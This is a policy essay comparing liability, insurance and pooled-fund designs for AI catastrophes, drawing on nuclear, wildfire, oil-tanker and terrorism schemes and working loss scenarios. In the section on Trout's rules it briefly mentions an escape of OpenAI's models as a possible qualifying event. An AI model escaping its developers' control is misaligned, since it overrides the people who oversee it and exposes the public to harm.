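The retrospective premiums might arrive slowly because the law limits how much owners pay in any one year, to protect them from a sudden bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018) reported a yearly limit of $19.0 million a reactor and warned that the limit could delay payments to the public. At that rate an owner would need more than eight years to pay today's maximum, although the yearly limit has probably risen since. Once payments pass 15 percent of the available money, a federal court must approve a plan for dividing the rest.

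The Act commits Congress only to considering whether victims need more than $16 billion, and it specifies no source for any further money. This is a weaker commitment than the guarantee New Zealand gives its homeowners.

The scheme's main test was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters gave families cash for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend, which some did. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families, and later settled a class action over economic losses.

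The last lawsuit over Three Mile Island ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident. By then the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, roughly half of the $140 million available in the private layer, so the other operators paid nothing. The accident is good evidence that a liability pool can get emergency money to victims within days, but it did not test whether nearly a hundred reactor owners would promptly pay a $15 billion bill.

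### Whether nuclear operators police each other

Sharing the cost of accidents should give operators a reason to care about one another's safety. If each of the 95 reactors had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the retrospective premiums, each owner could expect to pay about $1.5 million a year per reactor, nearly all of it for accidents at other plants. An inspection body that halved the risk everywhere would save the industry about $70 million a year. The owners would therefore have good reason to fund such a body together, though no single owner would pay for it alone.

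The nuclear industry has the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and passes on good practices. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites Joseph Rees's history of the institute to show how much power it can have. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

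But operators founded the institute only in 1979, after they saw from the Three Mile Island accident that one company's mistake could turn the public and regulators against all of them. They had owed retrospective premiums since 1975, so shared liability does not explain the timing. Trout accepts that peer pressure, fragile public trust and the constant threat of regulation were among the reasons self-regulation worked.

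The insurance that did most to support the institute mainly covers the plants themselves, and is not liability cover. It comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the utilities own, which requires its members to join the institute. After Three Mile Island, the regulator began requiring owners to hold insurance for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged site. The minimum is now $1.06 billion, and NEIL is the only company that provides this insurance. If one member's reactor melts down, the other members' money pays for the clean-up.

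There is strong evidence that operators police each other, but only weak evidence that shared liability made them do so. AI developers would lack some of the operators' other motives. An operator whose reactor melts down loses a plant worth billions of dollars, whereas a developer could withdraw a faulty model and release another a few weeks later. Most utilities in 1979 also had a local monopoly, so they could share embarrassing lessons without helping a competitor.

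### California's wildfire fund

California's constitution requires compensation when a public project damages private property. The state's courts have extended this rule, known as inverse condemnation, to private electricity companies. If a company's power line starts a fire, the company must pay for the burned property even if it did nothing wrong. Victims must prove negligence to be compensated for other harm, such as injuries. According to the California Earthquake Authority's *Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), no other state applies this strict standard to private utilities.

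The courts reasoned that a utility could spread the cost among its customers. In practice, a utility can add the cost of a fire to customers' bills only if the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity prices, decides that it managed its system prudently. Otherwise, its shareholders pay. The decision can come long after the fire, as in 2017, when the commission ruled that San Diego Gas & Electric had not been prudent before a fire in 2007.

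After the California wildfires of 2017 and 2018, Pacific Gas & Electric filed for bankruptcy, which automatically put survivors' claims on hold. Credit rating agencies threatened to downgrade the state's other two large utilities. In 2019 the legislature created a $21 billion fund to pay claims from fires that any of the three companies started. The California Earthquake Authority administers the fund.

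Shareholders contributed $10.5 billion. Customers are paying a similar total through a charge on their monthly bills, which raises about $700 million a year and lasts until the end of 2035. The fund was supposed to last 10 to 15 years, by which time safer equipment would have made large fires less common.

To use the fund and its liability protections, a utility needs a safety certificate from a state office. To get one, it must have a detailed fire prevention plan, a board that supervises safety, and executive pay that depends partly on safety. The commission still reviews the utility's conduct after a fire. A utility that acted imprudently must repay the fund, but the law caps the repayment for a utility with a valid certificate.

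The fund charges members in advance, checks their precautions before a fire, and can recover money from a careless member. This arrangement is a better basis for an AI scheme than Price-Anderson's equal shares, because a developer that took less care could end up paying more.

The prudence test would be harder to apply to AI. Standards for maintaining power lines are well established, but there is much less agreement about how to test a model before release. The commission needed ten years to judge one fire, so an AI regulator might still be judging a model long after its developer had stopped selling it. The test would work better for AI developers if a regulator updated the required precautions every year and judged each developer by the rules in force when it released its model.

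Californian utilities also have customers who cannot easily leave. They have to pay the wildfire charge to get electricity from the grid, but an AI developer that added a similar charge could lose business to a foreign competitor or a free model.

### One fire and a fund with three members

In January 2025 the Eaton fire killed 19 people near Los Angeles and destroyed much of the community of Altadena. Suspicion soon fell on an idle Southern California Edison transmission line. In August 2026 fire officials concluded that Edison's equipment had started the fire (Claims Journal, *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles*, 2026).

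Early estimates put the insured losses alone above $15 billion. One fire could therefore use most of a fund that three utilities were supposed to share for more than a decade, and customers are still paying for their half of it. There are also few large AI developers, so one accident could use most of their pool.

In late 2025, without waiting for the investigators, Edison began offering survivors direct payments, which made the fire eligible for money from the fund. It had offered more than $750 million by July 2026, according to *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (Insurance Journal, 2026). But *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026) reports that only a fraction of survivors had used the programme by October. Many probably expected to win more in court. An AI fund that made people give up their right to sue in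 return for quick money could have the same problem. Emergency payments that let people keep that right, like those after Three Mile Island, would probably reach more victims.

In September 2025 California passed SB 254, which set up a second account of up to $18 billion. It covers only fires that start on or after 19 September 2025, so claims from the Eaton fire cannot empty it. The law also required a report on how to improve or replace the fund.

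The report, published in April 2026, estimated that a fund would need about $36 billion to have a 75 percent chance of lasting 20 years, according to Risk & Insurance's *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund* (2026). If the risk were the same every year, the fund would have a 1.4 percent chance of running out each year, about five times the chance that the state's earthquake pool accepts. The report also listed options for reducing the utilities' liability, such as ending inverse condemnation for fires that utilities start, having the state pay for losses above the utilities' own pool, and stopping home insurers from recovering their costs from the utility responsible.

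Consumer Watchdog's *Opposition to CEA Recommendations Limiting Wildfire Survivors' Rights* (2026) complained that the report put no blame on the utilities, whose misconduct had caused a substantial share of the major fires in the past decade. This is a fair objection to ending strict liability, because a utility that had to pay for a fire only if someone proved it careless would have less reason to replace an old line before anyone noticed the danger.

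Governor Gavin Newsom proposed reducing what utilities owed some victims and barring home insurers from suing the utilities. ABC News' *California Legislature to vote on wildfire reforms after blocking key parts* (2026) reports that lawmakers refused, after survivors protested and insurers warned that they would have to raise premiums. Newsom and the legislature instead agreed on a narrower bill, SB 492, which was due for a vote on 1 September. It would speed up payments to survivors, stop hedge funds from profiting from survivors' claims, and forbid bonuses for a utility's executives if its equipment started a fire that damaged or destroyed more than 500 buildings.

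Governor Newsom said that the compromise did not secure the fund's long-term future and urged lawmakers to finish the work next year (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom statement on compromise to address wildfire risk, support fire survivors*, 2026). Edison's chief executive, Pedro Pizarro, has warned that waiting until 2027 will be costly (DiGangi, *Lack of wildfire reform is having 'dire and escalating impacts'*, 2026). If rating agencies cut Edison's credit rating to junk, its customers could face hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs (Claims Journal, *Edison CEO Warns Wildfire Impasse Risks Higher Customer Bills*, 2026). Edison has an interest in making delay sound expensive because it would gain from lower liability. But lenders do charge risky companies more, and a utility can often pass that cost on to its customers.

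These proposals would reduce the total cost of a fire only if they prevented damage or lowered legal costs. They mostly shift the cost among shareholders, electricity customers, people with home insurance and survivors. An AI pool would face similar demands after its first large loss, so its founders should decide beforehand who will refill it.

### Oil tankers

Oil spills can cross borders, as AI accidents might. Under treaties that followed the wreck of the tanker Torrey Canyon in 1967, a tanker's owner is strictly liable for pollution, up to a cap that depends on the ship's size. The owner of a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil in bulk must have insurance for this liability. Owners lose the cap if they cause the damage deliberately, or recklessly and knowing it will probably result.

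When an oil spill causes more damage than the shipowner's liability cap covers, an international fund pays the excess, up to a total of just under $300 million per spill, including the owner's share. A supplementary fund raises that limit to about $1 billion in the countries that have joined it. Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay for both funds. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the main fund at first paid only 15 percent of each approved claim because it expected the claims to exceed its limit.

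An AI scheme could divide costs the same way, with developers insuring the first layer and the cloud companies and large businesses that profit from their models paying for the next. The scheme should also copy the rule on recklessness, so that a developer that knowingly released a dangerous model would lose the protection of the cap. A treaty would be harder to copy because, as Tran warns, governments in an AI arms race may not cooperate.

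### Trout's rules for AI catastrophes

Trout proposes strict, exclusive and limited liability for AI developers, with compulsory insurance. These rules would apply only to "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, or what the system attacked. The escape of OpenAI's models in July might count even though it did little damage.

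Exclusive liability means that only the developer would owe the victims compensation. If an AI agent shut down a power grid, victims would not have to work out whether the developer, the firm that built the agent or the grid's operator was to blame. Insurers would also know which policy applied. But the grid operator might ignore a security warning because the developer would pay for any harm. The law should therefore let the developer recover money from a careless customer after the victims have been paid.

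Another of Trout's reasons for making the insurance compulsory is that the developers that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A premium forces an overconfident developer to pay before any accident, based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

The cap is the most controversial part of the plan. It seems to subsidise danger, because developers do not pay for harm above it. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what developers pay, so a cap well above their assets, together with compulsory insurance, would be an improvement.

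This is true of a poor developer but not of a rich one. In the earlier example, a $100 million safety programme halved a 1 percent annual chance of a $50 billion accident. Suppose the law capped liability at $15 billion, close to the size of the American nuclear scheme, and insurers charged premiums that fully reflected the risk.

| What the developer can pay | Yearly saving from the programme without a cap or insurance | Yearly saving with a $15 billion cap and compulsory insurance |
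|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $10 million | $75 million |
| $50 billion or more | $250 million | $75 million |

The capped scheme gives the poor developer more reason to take care, but not enough to make it adopt the programme. The rich developer, which would have adopted the programme without the scheme, now turns it down. In this example, the programme pays for itself only if the cap is above $20 billion.

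Trout suggests that raising a liability cap much above $200 billion would make developers cut back their activity without making them more careful. No experiment or past case supports that figure, and cutting back is sensible if an activity is too dangerous. A $200 billion cap would be hundreds of times larger than the $300 million of cover that OpenAI had reportedly arranged by 2025. Legislators can choose a low cap, which insurers can cover but which gives rich developers less reason to be careful, or a high cap, which leaves much of the liability uninsured. A high cap combined with compulsory insurance for a smaller amount seems better, because rich developers would still have their own money at stake.

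Trout and colleagues observe that Price-Anderson has made a modest profit for the US government. The government has collected fees and has not had to pay for a catastrophe. This profit does not show that the cap costs the public nothing, because the public still carries the risk of a catastrophe that costs more than $16 billion.

### When strict liability costs victims more

In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) argues that strict liability could hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers also have to insure against those injuries, they will add the cost to their prices, and customers will pay twice to insure the same harm.

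Suppose an AI medical assistant causes injuries that cost an average of $100 per user each year, and users' health insurance already pays most of that cost. Strict liability might lead the developer to prevent injuries that cost $10 per user. But if liability also adds $30 per user in legal and insurance costs, users will be $20 worse off.

Geistfeld's argument is persuasive for ordinary injuries to a product's own customers. Health insurers can sometimes recover their payments from the company responsible, which should reduce health premiums, but recovering them takes lawyers and time. Newsom's plan to stop home insurers from suing utilities would have removed such costs, but also let the utilities pay for less of the damage.

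The argument is weaker for catastrophes. The victims of a blackout may never have bought anything from the developer, so they would receive compensation without paying for it through higher prices. Many of their losses, such as a ruined business, might not be insured. The possible safety benefit is also much larger. Trout's plan avoids most of the duplication by applying strict liability only to catastrophes and near misses and leaving everyday injuries to the existing rules.

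### Making competitors pay

A developer's insurance may fall far short of the harm the developer causes. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that the other leading developers then pay the rest. The proposal is based on the guaranty associations that American states use to protect policyholders. When an insurer fails, the other insurers in the state contribute towards its unpaid claims.

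Suppose the developer with $2 billion in assets had four richer competitors. If it caused $50 billion of harm, it could pay $2 billion and each competitor would owe $12 billion. With a 1 percent chance of the accident each year, each competitor's expected cost is $120 million a year. The $100 million safety programme would reduce that by $60 million. If the four split the cost of the programme, each would pay $25 million and be $35 million a year better off.

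The best argument for joint liability is that it brings money and expertise to the problem of a small, reckless developer, which no threat of a lawsuit could fix. Friedman also expects developers to share tools that make AI systems safer, because they would all save money when a competitor used them. But each of the four developers would prefer the other three to pay, so joint liability would probably achieve little unless they could make binding agreements.

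Friedman would divide the bill among developers according to risk, using a formula based on each developer's computing power, model size and AI revenue. This formula, like a fee based on computing power alone, would charge careful and careless developers of the same size the same amount, so it would need a rebate for precautions.

The developer responsible would normally have to spend everything it could before its competitors paid, to limit moral hazard. Friedman would allow exceptions, because bankruptcy might interrupt important safety work or transfer dangerous technology to less trustworthy owners. Competitors could then lend the developer the money. California's experience supports having an alternative to bankruptcy, since Pacific Gas & Electric's bankruptcy froze survivors' claims. But a developer that expected an exception would have less to fear from an accident, so the law should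 still make its shareholders lose most of their investment.

The small number of developers is a more basic problem. If the $48 billion in the example were divided among 95 reactors, the owners would pay about $500 million per reactor. Four AI companies would owe $12 billion each, perhaps just as the accident was lowering their stock prices. If one of them could not pay, the other three would owe $16 billion each. Under joint liability, one developer's bankruptcy could lead to another's, so each company's contribution needs a limit, with another source of money to cover losses above it.

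A large developer might also have to guarantee a newcomer whose safety practices it could not inspect. This would give established companies a good excuse to demand rules that kept newcomers out. A foreign developer might sell its models in the United States and refuse to pay its share. Making payment a condition of access to the American market would help, but not with models that anyone can download.

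### A mutual owned by developers

The leading developers could put joint liability into practice through a mutual insurer that they would own, fund and buy their catastrophe cover from. Trout and colleagues call this approach promising because mutuals have the best record of combining insurance with effective private rules. The mutual could employ its own engineers, refuse cover to a member that failed an inspection, and pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone.

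Trout and colleagues expect ordinary insurers to help run the mutual but not to provide most of its money. Governments could contribute information from their security agencies, which test some models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to design weapons. The agencies could give the mutual a summary score without revealing classified details, which would help it set prices based on more than size.

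If five developers each promised to pay $3 billion after an accident, they could match the $15 billion of retrospective premiums in the nuclear scheme. Each would be promising about 19 times what a reactor owner owes for one reactor. Very rich companies might be able to do this, particularly if they had to deposit some of the money in advance. But only five members would share a loss, and Edison's fire shows how quickly one member can exhaust such a pool. The mutual would need reinsurance, catastrophe bonds or a government backstop to cover losses beyond what its members had promised.

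Cooperation between competitors also raises antitrust questions. American courts judge many agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably pass this test, but suggests that Congress add an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

The exemption would have to be narrow. It could cover sharing reports of dangerous failures, which does little harm to competition, but not agreeing on prices, which does a great deal. Agreements on release dates are harder to classify. Delaying a dangerous model until it passed a test might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also protect the members' current products from a better one. A mutual could reduce this risk by letting its own engineers see each developer's plans and telling the other members only whether the model had passed.

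If the law required every leading developer to buy cover from the mutual, its members could also shut down a competitor by refusing to cover it. Four members could vote against a fifth developer because its systems were unsafe, or because it was taking their customers. Independent directors should therefore decide on membership, and a developer that lost its cover should be able to appeal quickly to a regulator.

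## One AI accident under four designs

Victims of the same AI accident would fare very differently under a federal backstop, a shared liability pool, a capped fund and a parametric scheme. Comparing these designs requires an estimate of the harm, but the published estimates measure different things.

### What the loss estimates measure

AI losses so far are small by the standards of disasters. CSIS lists cases ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's invented refund policy cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, cites a Florida jury's award of $243 million over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. It sorts possible AI catastrophes into six families, such as bad decisions with physical consequences and failures in the AI supply chain. It doesn't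 estimate the cost of any of them, so any figure has to be based on other disasters.

| Scenario | Estimated loss | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Long outage at a major cloud provider | $14.3 billion | Claims on American cyber insurance |
| Large-scale loss of data | More than $22 billion | Claims on American cyber insurance |
| Cyberattack on a major payments system | $3.5 trillion | Lost world output over five years |
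| Human pandemic | $13.6 trillion | Lost world output over five years |
| AI disaster | About $100 billion, then several trillion | Direct damage, then lost American output over five years |

The first two figures come from a study by the broker Guy Carpenter and CyberCube, which Insurance Journal (2019) reported. They are based on the cyber coverage that companies had bought by then, so they exclude uninsured losses and are now out of date. They were far above what insurers pay in a normal year. The Casualty Actuarial Society (CAS) puts insured cyber losses at $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025, up from $500 million in 2019.

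Cyber scenarios may be a fair guide to some AI accidents. According to CAS's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, Guy Carpenter's analysts think AI alone does not create the kind of shared weak point that usually worries catastrophe modellers, but will probably make cyber events more frequent and severe.

Lloyd's (2023) produced the payments scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. The $3.5 trillion is the probability-weighted average cost of three versions, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The probabilities are hard to interpret because Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32 percent chance of happening within five years but also calls it a one-in-30-year event, which would have about a 16 percent chance over that time.

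The pandemic figure from Lloyd's (2024) ranges from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. It gives some idea of what an AI-assisted biological attack could cost, but not of how likely one is.

The $100 billion case comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, and rests on an analogy with cyber catastrophe studies and the attacks of 11 September 2001. By the report's figures, those attacks destroyed about $56 billion of life and property in today's money and cost about $150 billion in all, less than three times the direct damage. For $100 billion of damage to cause several trillion dollars of lost output, the multiple would have to be at least 20. Trout and colleagues argue that federal help limited the harm after 2001, and that the American economy now depends heavily on AI investment. Both points make a larger multiple plausible, but they don't establish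 how large it would be.

Lost output is also a poor measure of what a developer would owe. Courts often don't make defendants pay for purely financial losses suffered by strangers, so an accident that cost the economy $3 trillion might produce far smaller legal claims. The $100 billion used below means harm for which the developer is legally liable, and was chosen as a convenient size for testing the designs rather than as a forecast.

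### The accident and the assumptions

Suppose that a model from one of five leading developers causes $100 billion of harm to a million people and businesses, an average of $100,000 each. None of them has dealt with the developer, and courts hold it liable for all the harm. As in the earlier examples, the accident had a 1 percent chance each year, which a safety programme costing $100 million a year would have halved. All these figures are assumptions, and the calculations ignore interest and legal costs. For now, they also leave out anything the developer could pay beyond its share of the scheme.

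| Design | Assumed terms | Where the terms come from |
|---|---|---|
| Backstop like TRIA | Insurers with $10 billion of relevant premiums share the claims in proportion to those premiums; 20 percent retention; state pays 80 percent above it; $100 billion cap | The percentages and cap are TRIA's; the premium total and the even split are invented |
| Shared liability | A $0.5 billion policy, then up to $5 billion from each of the five developers | The policy limit is the nuclear scheme's; the $5 billion is invented |
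| Capped fund | $20 billion already saved | Invented; a levy of $500 million a year would take 40 years to raise it |
| Parametric scheme | A fixed $5 billion, paid into a trust for victims | The most that Reti and Weil expect the market for AI catastrophe bonds to supply within years |

### A $100 billion loss

Under the backstop, insurers would first pay their retention of $2 billion and then a fifth of the remaining $98 billion, or $19.6 billion, for a total of $21.6 billion. The state would pay the other $78.4 billion, and victims would receive everything they were owed.

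That result requires someone to have insured the whole loss. Trout found that the companies with the most commercial cover, such as airlines and nuclear operators, have no more than about $20 billion each, even when they combine several policies. AI developers have far less. OpenAI had reportedly arranged $300 million of cover by 2025. If a policy of that size were the only insurance covering the accident, the claim would fall within the insurers' retention, so the state would pay nothing and victims would receive 0.3% of their losses.

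Exclusions have the same effect on policies held by other firms that share the blame. If exclusions left only $10 billion of the loss covered, insurers would pay $3.6 billion and the state $6.4 billion, leaving $90 billion uninsured. A government could require insurers to offer the cover, as TRIA does, but customers could still turn it down or buy low limits. A backstop therefore needs a law that makes developers buy large amounts of cover.

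If developers did buy it, taxpayers would probably never get their $78.4 billion back. Under TRIA's formula, insurers would have paid so much that the Treasury would not be required to recover anything. It could still add a surcharge of up to 3 percent, but on $10 billion of premiums that would raise $300 million a year, so full recovery would take more than 260 years. Trout proposes charging in advance, which would require a fee of about $784 million a year to cover the expected cost.

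The shared liability scheme would pay $25.5 billion and leave $74.5 billion unpaid. If the accident bankrupted the responsible developer before it paid its $5 billion, victims would receive only $20.5 billion. Removing the limit on each developer's share would fill the gap in theory, but each of the five would owe $19.9 billion if they paid equally. Lawfare compares Friedman's risk-based shares with the formula-based charges that banks pay to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects American bank deposits.

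The capped fund would pay 20 cents on the dollar, or $20,000 to the average victim, but it would have to hold back part of the money until the total of all claims was known.

The parametric scheme could pay within about two weeks, as CCRIF does. If it divided the money equally, each victim would get $5,000. A shop that lost $1,000 of sales would make a profit, while a family that lost a $300,000 house would receive less than 2 percent of its loss. At the prices Reti and Weil estimate in AI Frontiers, $5 billion of cover would cost developers $500 million to $700 million a year.

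| Design | Victims receive | When | Taxpayers pay | Yearly saving from the safety programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop, every loss insured | $100 billion | Mostly after courts settle liability | $78.4 billion | $108 million |
| Backstop, $0.3 billion insured | $0.3 billion | Mostly after courts settle liability | Nothing | $1.5 million |
| Shared liability | $25.5 billion | Emergency money in days, the rest over years | Nothing | $127.5 million |
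| Capped fund | $20 billion | First payments in weeks, the rest over years | Nothing | $100 million |
| Parametric scheme | $5 billion | About two weeks | Nothing | $25 million |

"Nothing" means that the state has not promised to pay anything. It would probably still face higher public health care bills and demands for aid from people whose losses totaled $75 billion or more.

The last column shows the expected yearly saving to everyone who pays into the scheme. The safety programme prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, but under every design the payers save less than half of that. Under the two best-funded private designs, the saving roughly matches the programme's $100 million cost, but the developer that runs the programme would not automatically receive it. With shared liability, $100 million of the $127.5 million saving goes to the developer's four competitors, $25 million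 to the developer and the rest to its insurer. In a fund with a flat levy, the developer would save nothing. Under the backstop, the developer's insurers would have to pass on nearly all of their $108 million saving as a discount for the developer to recover the programme's cost.

### Combining the layers

These designs can be combined. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private liability insurance for frontier developers, an industry-run pool for recurring but non-catastrophic losses, and federal reinsurance for extreme events. The proposal draws on insurance for nuclear power, terrorism, crops, floods and medical malpractice.

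With the amounts assumed above, the private policy would pay the first $0.5 billion of the accident. If the pool could spend its $25 billion on a catastrophe, the state would pay the remaining $74.5 billion. If the pool paid only for recurring losses, as Stetler's working paper describes it, the state would pay $99.5 billion. The nuclear scheme instead reserves the industry's shared money for the largest accidents. That seems better for AI as well, because a developer can usually pay for its own small accidents, and sharing their cost would weaken its reason to prevent them.

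Federal reinsurance for losses above $0.5 billion would pay nothing if the compulsory policy were capped at that amount, because the insurer would owe nothing more. The law would have to either require a policy for the full $100 billion and let the insurer pass nearly all of that liability on to the government, or let victims claim from the government directly.

In the law-journal version, Stetler argues that the system would also produce information about AI risks and help detect threats earlier. This is plausible if insurers and the pool bear enough of the loss to make investigation worth paying for. An insurer that kept half a billion dollars of a $100 billion risk would have little reason to study the rest.

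CSIS recommends similar layers and cites the report by Trout and colleagues for a private retention of about $500 million and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The report does not propose these amounts for AI. The $500 million comes from its description of the existing nuclear scheme, which also has a second layer of about $13 billion. The report uses "low tens of billions" for catastrophes that would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and it labels the proportions in its diagram of AI cover as illustrative. Legislators should not treat the sizes in the CSIS paper as calculated for AI.

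### A $1 billion loss and a $1 trillion loss

The ranking of the designs changes with the size of the accident. The table shows how many cents victims would receive per dollar of loss, under the same assumptions.

| Design | $1 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backstop, every loss insured | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Backstop, $0.3 billion insured | 30 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Shared liability | 100 | 25.5 | 2.6 |
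| Capped fund | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Parametric scheme | 0 or 100 | 5 | 0.5 |

If the accident causes $1 billion in losses, three of the designs pay in full and taxpayers owe nothing. The parametric scheme's trigger might not be met. If it were, the trust would hold five times what victims had lost.

The shared scheme has a different problem with an accident of this size. After the first $0.5 billion, each of the five developers would pay $100 million, so the one responsible would pay no more than the others. Making the responsible developer pay the first several billion dollars alone would fix this, if it had the money.

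At $1 trillion, no design pays more than a tenth of the harm. The backstop does best, but TRIA's terms limit it to $100 billion of insured losses. Without that cap, and with every loss insured, insurers would owe $201.6 billion and the state $798.4 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, so the accident would take 18 percent of the money that also backs claims for car crashes, fires and hurricanes. A disaster can also do more than $1 trillion of harm. Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from Covid-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone.

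### What the developer could pay

These results all change if the developer can pay for much of the harm itself. The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that developers can't. Trout tested this in 2025 by asking which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive the cost of the accident. By mid-2025 each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value in the low trillions. Smaller developers probably could not, since Mistral's annual revenue was about $30 million and Cohere's about $100 million. OpenAI's and Anthropic's survival would depend on whether investors gave them more money after the accident or tried to withdraw their money.

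Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay is not the main reason developers take too little care. Shavell's model counts only a firm's current assets, but a real company also wants to keep the future profits it would lose in bankruptcy. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share matters more. This is an intuition rather than evidence, though it fits how much these companies spend to stay ahead. It also concerns developers' incentives, not whether they could pay victims, and $100 billion would be harder to pay than $20 billion.

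A company worth $2 trillion should still be able to raise $100 billion to pay victims. It could sell new shares worth 5 percent of its value, or 10 percent if the accident had halved its share price. Victims could rely on this money only if they could claim against the parent company, not just a subsidiary with few assets.

Trout's figures for Anthropic, which put its revenue at about $2 billion a year, are out of date because the company has grown so fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $131 billion on hand. On paper, Anthropic could pay victims $100 billion and have $31 billion left.

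Anthropic has also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If an accident drove away its customers, it might be unable to keep those promises and have to file for bankruptcy. Victims would then normally have to share what was left with its other unsecured creditors, including the computing suppliers. Suppose the $131 billion were all that remained. If the suppliers claimed the full $800 billion, each creditor would get about 15 cents on the dollar, and victims would receive about $15 billion. If the suppliers resold most of the computing power and claimed only $200 billion, victims would receive about $44 billion. Both figures are rough, because some contracts may be cancellable and Anthropic's models and remaining business would be worth something.

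For a $100 billion accident, the premise that developers are judgment-proof is therefore wrong for the richest companies and doubtful for a developer in Anthropic's position. For small developers, it is right even at $1 billion. At $1 trillion it is probably right for all of them, because the accident would lower their share prices just when they needed to sell shares to pay for the damage.

A liability cap would therefore cost a rich developer's victims a lot of money. If the shared scheme also limited total liability to its $25.5 billion, as the nuclear law does with its own layers, a company worth $2 trillion would not have to pay the remaining $74.5 billion, even though it could. Without the cap, victims could collect the rest, and the developer would have good reason to adopt the safety programme. A small developer doesn't have that kind of wealth, so its victims would depend almost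 entirely on the scheme.

Even a rich developer might be unable to pay its victims, because courts might take years to decide a $100 billion case and the company could spend its cash on data centres long before then. The law could require developers to put some of the money in a trust that only victims can claim from. A $20 billion trust would tie up about 15 percent of what Anthropic has on hand, and the money would still be available to victims if the company went bankrupt.
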